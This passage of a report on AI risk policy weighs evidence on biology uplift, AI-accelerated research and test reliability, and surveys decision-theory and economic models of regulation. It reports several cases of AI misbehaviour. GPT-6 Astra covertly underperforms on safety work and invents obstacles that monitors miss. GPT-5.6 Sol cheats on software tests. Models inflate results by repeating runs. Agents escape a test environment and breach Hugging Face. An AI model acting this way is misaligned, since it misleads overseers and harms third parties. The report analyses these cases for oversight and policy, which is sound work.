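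Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

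So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Specialists and superforecasters had expected many more people to finish, 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without it.

The participants' experience partly explains why AI did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from watching than from reading. The models also often recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that a beginner might miss. An expert would be more likely to catch them, so a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist.

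Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models have appeared since the trial and beginners may learn to get more help from them. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

Developers have since become more cautious about their own models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

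These judgments are consistent with the trial, because they concern models released more than a year later and a company can take precautions before anyone has shown in a laboratory that a model helps. But without such evidence, the case for binding rules is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, where testers watched the models do the whole task.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI is accelerating its own development, governments have less time to respond to its other dangers. The most detailed evidence of whether this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

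METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about that estimate. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

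METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index favors work that is easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

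Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence means the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

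Epoch AI tested a harder ability, inventing something new without help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to devise a better method for the later stages of training a model. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

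Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that one would score well by luck. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Neither matched the human paper's result, though both had probably seen the paper in training. These tests covered a single research problem, so they can't show how AI would do on others.

Kirgis and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues on this basis that success on easily checked tasks is weak evidence of progress toward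 recursive self-improvement.

The two sets of findings are compatible. At Anthropic, people choose the research problems and judge the answers, and AI helps them work faster. Epoch and Kirgis's team asked the AI to choose the problems and judge the answers as well. A company could double its pace for years without having a system that can replace its researchers, although faster progress would probably bring such a system sooner.

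The main dispute is over how soon full self-improvement could arrive. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. METR gives this some support, since it saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it said it had little confidence in this conclusion after changing its mind several times during the work. Extrapolating from assisted to independent research also assumes that AI systems will get better at choosing good problems as quickly as they have at programming, which the Epoch results give reason to doubt.

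METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more directly useful for policy. METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true but misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

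### Whether test results can be trusted

Capability tests work best when a model does as well as it can, because a low score then means low ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research than it could, without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research into new capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. The lower rate coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. The problem was the model's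 concealment, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap grew during a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The six-point difference on one group of tasks shows that a model's score can depend on the apparent purpose of the work, even when the difficulty is the same. This is not evidence of a plan against humans, but the same effect could in principle lower a model's score on a test for dangerous abilities and falsely reassure a regulator.

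Scores can also be too high or meaningless. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tests more often than any other publicly tested model. Its estimates of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered none of those figures reliable. It was somewhat reassured by how obvious the cheating was, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. OpenAI's monitors had caught Sol's cheating but mostly failed to catch Astra's underperformance.

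Testing before release also misses problems that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

### The July breach and the September pause

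The clearest case of harm outside the laboratory occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents using these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Underhill (2026) writes in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that an internal research model OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity.

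Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to the software it shipped. The agents also entered four accounts at other online services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

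Hugging Face noticed the attack using its own AI tools and contained it on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence in its own logs on July 18 and 19, according to Rescana's timeline, and publicly took responsibility on July 21. The head of Hugging Face said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

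Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts OpenAI's thin first account of the breach with the detailed one from Hugging Face, the victim. Fortune (2026) reports that at a conference in August, OpenAI staff traced the breach to an internal test of an unreleased model on May 7, two months before the attack. A longer technical report followed later in August.

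The breach can reasonably be seen both as an early warning and as a contained accident. The damage was limited, and ordinary security work at Hugging Face stopped the attack within days. But Hugging Face detected it before OpenAI did. The usual objection that laboratory conditions are artificial is also weaker here. OpenAI had artificially weakened the safeguards, but doing so exposed real customers' data.

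In a second failure two months later, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI describes the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

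Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but together they are good evidence that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of an agent. They are only weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Without a general duty to report such failures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has more of them than its competitors or discloses more.

### Testing, licensing or a pause

Mandatory testing needs the least evidence to justify it, because it commits a government only to finding out what a model can do and acting on a bad result. The hacking results are sufficient evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time and the next generation never failed it, so a regulator that relied on last year's assessment would have been badly wrong. Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that no developer should have the final say on whether its own model is safe to release. AISI's inability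 to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards and Anthropic's wording about its research speed are good examples of why.

Both OpenAI incidents involved models in training or internal evaluation, so a power to block public releases, such as Amodei proposed in June, would have prevented neither. To cover such failures, a testing rule would have to apply before a company lets a model act on the company's systems. OpenAI voluntarily adopted a test like this for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass the company's alignment evaluation before internal use. Astra was still found to have covertly underperformed, so passing one such test does not prove that a model behaves well.

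Licensing requires stronger evidence because a licensing authority has to decide that a model is safe enough, and current tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that solves Zero Energy clearly has the ability being tested, but a model might fail because of a small budget, poor tools or a lack of effort. A license that depended on low scores would therefore rest on the less reliable kind of result.

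An authority could instead license the developer's precautions. Inspectors can check whether a training system has internet access, how quickly staff can shut it down and whether anyone reads the logs. The July and September failures support such requirements fairly directly. These requirements would do little about open-weight models made elsewhere, so defenders would still have to improve their networks.

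Justifying a general pause requires evidence that the danger is growing faster than developers and governments can handle it. METR's finding is the best argument for a pause, since faster progress leaves less time to fix each new problem. But the finding is uncertain by a factor of more than two, covers one company and concerns research that people direct. OpenAI's stop lasted 11 days and ended when the company had changed its containment. It is a useful precedent for halting work after a specific failure, but offers little guidance on whether every developer should stop for months without such a failure.

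The case would be considerably stronger if, for example, an AI system without help invented training methods as good as those of human researchers, or broke into well-defended networks while a security team was trying to stop it. By early December 2026, published tests had shown neither.

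## Whether a disputed chance of disaster justifies acting now

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while informed people's estimates of the chance of disaster still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several rules for such cases. Some require an estimate of the probability, while others are meant to work without one.

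### The expected-value rule

The best-known rule is that a government should take a precaution if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The expected benefit is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million per life, roughly the value federal agencies use when they judge safety rules. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the median skeptic put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. A control that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth about $400 billion on the skeptics' estimate (0.012% of the loss) and about $68 trillion on the worried group's (2% of the loss).

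These figures are illustrative. Counting other countries or future generations would raise them, and discounting harms that may be decades away would lower them. Still, people who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree on a policy by applying the rule. A control that costs $100 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth passes on either estimate, while an equally effective one that costs $1 trillion passes only on the higher estimate.

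It is harder to tell whether a control would reduce the risk at all. If the worried group is right, a control that lowers the risk from American companies by 2 percentage points but raises the risk from elsewhere by 2.5 points would cause a net expected loss of $17 trillion. A huge potential loss makes the decision more important, but it doesn't show whether to adopt the control.

Controls on AI could backfire. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. If many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, add that if democracies restricted research, it would almost certainly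 continue in authoritarian states. They also think AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

These objections apply to some controls more than others. A pause in one country could drive research abroad, and a costly license could leave only the richest companies in business. A requirement to test models is less likely to do either.

### Small chances of enormous losses

Under the expected-value rule, a larger loss deserves attention at a lower probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) wants this principle to be as familiar as the warning that correlation is not causation. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

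For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the risk that can be dismissed. That is about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. A risk above this limit is worth investigating, but it doesn't necessarily justify strict controls. If avoiding the disaster is worth $3.4 quadrillion, eliminating a 1-in-10-million risk of it is worth $340 million. That would justify a good deal of research, but not controls that cost billions.

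The same reasoning becomes absurd if extinction counts as an infinite loss. Any probability above zero then justifies any sacrifice to prevent it, and even the most far-fetched extinction scenario outweighs every other concern. Critics compare the case for AI controls with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. If AI might also prevent an extinction, as Winter and Bullock suggest, the possible loss is infinite with or without controls, and the calculation cannot show which is better.

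In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio replies that the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is not a tiny probability, and that a loss can be unacceptable without being infinite. Even the skeptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800. The comparison with Pascal's wager therefore fails against anyone who accepts estimates of this size, though it works better against someone who gives no estimate and relies only on how terrible extinction would be.

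### Rules for unknown probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no sound basis. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do if they are right. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range. They can then use break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The $100 billion control above passes for the same reason. But break-even analysis can't determine whether a rule is worth adopting if its benefits might be zero or negative, as they are for a control that backfires.

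The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting without proof of harm. The strictest version forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its proponents prove it safe. Winter and Bullock expect this version to rule out very powerful AI for the foreseeable future. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that the principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. A ban on AI might prevent the development of medicines that would have saved lives, so nobody could prove the ban safe either. The European Union uses a milder version that also counts the costs of regulating, so it is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

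Maximin is more exact: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends the $50 option, which seems sensible if one has no idea of the odds. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends maximin only under these conditions:

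- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

The threat must also be realistic. AI arguably meets all of these conditions except the one about gains. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. A society that paid to prevent every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to spend on preventing harms that are nearly certain.

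In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general. According to the 2024 paper, it is most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require giving up much. Mandatory testing fits these conditions fairly well because it delays most benefits only briefly. A permanent ban on superintelligence fits them badly unless narrower AI can provide most of the same benefits. Maximin would give no reason to prefer a national ban that left other countries free to cause the same catastrophe, since the worst case would be the same with or without the ban.

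In the 2024 paper, Sunstein still considers it reasonable for governments to take strong protective measures, for AI as well as for pandemics, when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent. He accepts that some of these precautions will prove excessive.

### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a more radical conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It is hard to learn from limited data how likely extreme events are. Allowing for this ignorance fattens the tails of a probability distribution, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the disasters get worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss can be infinite, a result Weitzman named the Dismal Theorem.

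*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simplified version, in which c is consumption, the goods and services people have to live on. Its value to them, or utility, is proportional to −1/c^(α−1), where α is greater than 1 and measures their aversion to risk. As c approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

Suppose the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying utility by probability gives a quantity proportional to −c^(k+1−α). Its integral down to zero consumption is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α. The expected loss is therefore finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite, because the result also depends on how strongly people fear ruin.

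Nordhaus objects that this utility function has unrealistic consequences. It implies that people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive. If the end of civilization is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite again. The example with 340 million Americans relies on the same assumption.

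Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that the tails of their distribution did not seem fat enough to produce an infinite loss. This finding is weaker evidence about extinction, because no historical record can include a disaster that nobody survived.

Nordhaus also objects that the Dismal Theorem describes how bad the future might be without including any policies, and this objection matters more for AI. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. Likewise, the possibility of extinction supports a license for AI only if the license would make extinction less likely. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason not to base policy only on the most likely outcome, because most of the expected harm may come from an unlikely one.

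### Option value and lasting mistakes

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. It may matter here because Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes a catastrophic loss of control over AI as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may reveal whether it is. The essay compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

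An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a restriction that costs $100 billion would fully prevent it. A government that restricts now pays $100 billion for certain. A government that waits for a clear warning pays only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is $10 billion if the warning always comes in time. But the warning may come too late, and how much of that risk is worth taking depends on the size of the loss:

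| Loss if the warning comes too late | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a late warning is below |
|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 47% |
| $20 trillion | 4.5% |
| $3.4 quadrillion | 0.03% |

The percentages apply if the danger is real. If the chance that it is real were only 0.1%, the limit for the largest loss would rise to about 3%. Waiting is therefore often reasonable for large but limited harms. For extinction, waiting requires great confidence in the warning or serious doubt that the restriction would work.

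Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the powers governments take to control AI could permanently expand government, because later technologies will raise similar fears.

The essay's own examples of government control are mixed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions. By contrast, Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorist attacks with dynamite. A bad regulator can do damage for decades, but a later government can at least try to repair it, which nobody could do after human extinction. This difference favors controls, provided they reduce the risk.

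David Collingridge described the underlying problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California legislators passed in 2024, shows both sides of the dilemma. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that this limit would have been more or less obsolete within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

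Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he and several members of Congress objected that nobody had observed the future harms it was meant to prevent. If only observed harm counts as evidence, a government can never act in time against a catastrophe that happens once. Test results can supply some of the missing evidence. Requiring testing and reporting therefore makes the dilemma less severe, because it produces knowledge while the technology is still easy to change.

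### Paying for harm afterward

Another option is to leave companies free to act and make them pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that this works well if companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, but badly if the harm could exceed everything a company owns or if victims may never manage to sue.

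Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Eliminating that risk would be worth up to $10 billion to society. But the company can lose no more than $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, which is a twentieth of what prevention could be worth to society.

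Kolt (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. Developers are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause, and competition pushes them to build more capable systems whatever the consequences. Both lead them to spend too little on safety.

Liability could still deter smaller accidents. OpenAI can presumably afford to compensate Hugging Face for the July break-in, but no company could pay for an engineered pandemic. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports setting rules in advance to prevent the largest harms. It also counts against very detailed rules, because AI companies know much more about their models than regulators do. Mandatory disclosure and outside testing would give regulators more of that knowledge.

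### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI creates real dangers but prefer to make society better able to withstand them. Their 2026 essay calls for stronger justification when a measure acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Requiring a license for AI models would do the first two, because it would restrict companies to prevent crimes that others might commit with their products.

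They point to software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, had better access to their own systems, and ended up better protected. The authors admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

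Many of the measures they recommend should help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on risks. Others could backfire. Encouraging open-weight models, for example, would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. The 2025 essay advises governments to pursue these riskier measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

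Winter and Bullock propose a similar strategy that prepares more explicitly for later restrictions. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now, while spending almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers that they could use quickly. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth its cost, given what is at stake. This is another expected-value argument, so it also depends on the measures not making things worse. Winter and Bullock try to ensure this by choosing measures that cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation.

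Resilience works only if people survive the initial disaster and defenders can keep up. Bengio doubts that defenders always can, because an attacker may choose the field where attack is easiest. Someone could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it widely before defenders had a cure. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would make that harder, but it would do little against a superintelligence that had escaped human control. AISI's December hacking results also weaken the case for Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about software security, but they don't refute it, because no human defenders were watching the test network.

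More broadly, Bengio argues that the burden of proof falls on skeptics. Because nobody knows how to ensure that AI more capable than people would behave as its developers intend, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He agrees that expert polls cannot drive policy alone, but thinks it plausible enough to justify action that someone will build a superintelligence and that it will have dangerous goals. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to create, so he wants governments to start before they know when such a system will arrive. He would accept finding a cure for cancer a bit later if safety required it.

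This is a good answer to people who would ignore the danger, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want a different kind of action. Evidence that AI could be catastrophic doesn't show that licensing would work better than resilience. The two approaches can also support each other. In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

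### Triggers agreed in advance

A legislature could compromise between acting now and waiting by passing a strict rule today that takes effect only under a stated condition, for example once an AI system can break into well-defended networks without help. Winter and Bullock recommend such if-then rules because they adapt better to a technology that nobody can predict. These rules are also easier to agree on. A skeptic can accept one because they expect the condition never to arise, while a worried person gets a commitment that will be in place if it does.

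The main weakness of a trigger is that it may go off too late. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond. The trigger must then go off at one-eighth of the dangerous level, when the capability may still look harmless. Institutions are often bad at anticipating such growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

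The measurement can also fail if a model secretly underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. And a developer might use a dangerous model internally before any outsider tests it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider the related claim that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, by refusing to build it, denying it access to weapons, or switching it off. They doubt that people could rely on the chances that come only after a superintelligence exists, because it might be able to manipulate people and make money on financial markets to get the resources it needs.

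A trigger for development controls should therefore depend on earlier abilities, such as devising better training methods without help, and the agency that enforces the controls should already have staff and legal powers. An early trigger will cause some false alarms. These would do less harm if the controls expired unless legislators renewed them.

### Which arguments carry over to guaranteed income

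Expected-value reasoning applies to job loss, but the harm of mass unemployment is finite, so it has no counterpart to Weitzman's infinite loss. Shavell's argument doesn't carry over well either, because a company that replaces workers with AI generally owes them no damages, and the harm comes from the product working as intended. Taxing AI companies to pay for a guaranteed income is a way to share the gains rather than prevent accidents.

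Maximin's concern for the worst off still applies in a milder form. Sunstein cites research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose how to distribute goods. Most wanted the highest average well-being, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. This supports an income floor with or without AI, but it doesn't show that payments should go to everyone. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also back stronger safety nets and compensation for people who lose from automation. Helping people who have lost their income would be useful whether the cause was AI or an ordinary recession.

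Keeping options open is a stronger reason to delay guaranteed income than to delay action against catastrophe. An unnecessary program would be expensive, and people who relied on the payments would resist losing them, but later governments could still reduce or redesign it. Starting too late would also do lasting harm to some people, who might lose their homes or their health. A government could limit that harm by building the payment system in advance and paying arrears once it started.

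Triggers therefore work better for guaranteed income than for protection against extinction. Statistical agencies already track employment, and a warning six months late would still leave time to help most of the people affected.

The main exception is Bores's warning that a few companies may capture the wealth before payments begin. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, since a claim on AI profits may be easiest to establish before anyone knows how large they will be. That is a reason to settle the tax or the public's ownership share early, even if the payments start later.

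## Economic models of trading growth for safety

A few economists have modeled AI controls as reducing growth and medical progress, and then calculated how much risk a society should accept to obtain both. Their answers range from stopping at once to accepting a 97% risk of extinction, depending on the model. The results show which assumptions lead to which policy, but not how large the risk is, because the modelers have to supply that number as an input. They also don't show whether licensing would make AI safer, because none of the models includes a licensing authority.

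### Jones's stopping rule

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built the best-known of these models. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone.

Using the AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Each year of use carries a risk δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Death has a utility of zero. Society then chooses T to maximize its expected utility:

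e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is extra consumption of g × c, and multiplying it by marginal utility, u′(c), gives its value to people. The cost is an added probability δ of losing everything, u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal:

g × u′(c) × c = δ × u(c), or u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth society gets per unit of risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so the left side rises. The AI should stop when the two sides are equal.

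Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the left side starts at about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the right side is 10. Jones made up the risk figure to illustrate the method.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

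- With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀), which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses its value faster. The value of a year of life is 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. That takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

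The difference is so large because utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. People who are already well off are close to that ceiling, so even enormous wealth would add little to their utility, while extinction would take away everything they have. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) writes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, but people do need more years to enjoy a high standard of living.

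The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If δ is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5. That is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. At 1%, it should use the AI for 40 years. Forecasters disagree about the risk by far more than this one percentage point.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The first model leaves out ordinary growth and any medical benefits of AI. Jones adds both in a second one, in which adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest risk worth accepting is then:

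| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For cautious people, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth. Extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but extra years of life keep their value, and those years are also what extinction would take away. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may therefore reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI if AI could cure the cancer.

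This argument treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits. The argument also depends on AI doubling life expectancy, from 100 years to 200 in the model.

If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as society gives future generations more weight. But the acceptable risk can exceed 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because those generations would live longer too.

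Jones's model also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to consider pauses that allow for progress on safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. The corrected code shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what safety is worth. He starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by limiting their own economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a comparable effort might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the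 right amount.

A calculation based on the value of a life gives a similar answer. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year.

But people should pay that much only if the money removes the risk. Jones's formula for the best share of GDP to spend, s, therefore has three factors:

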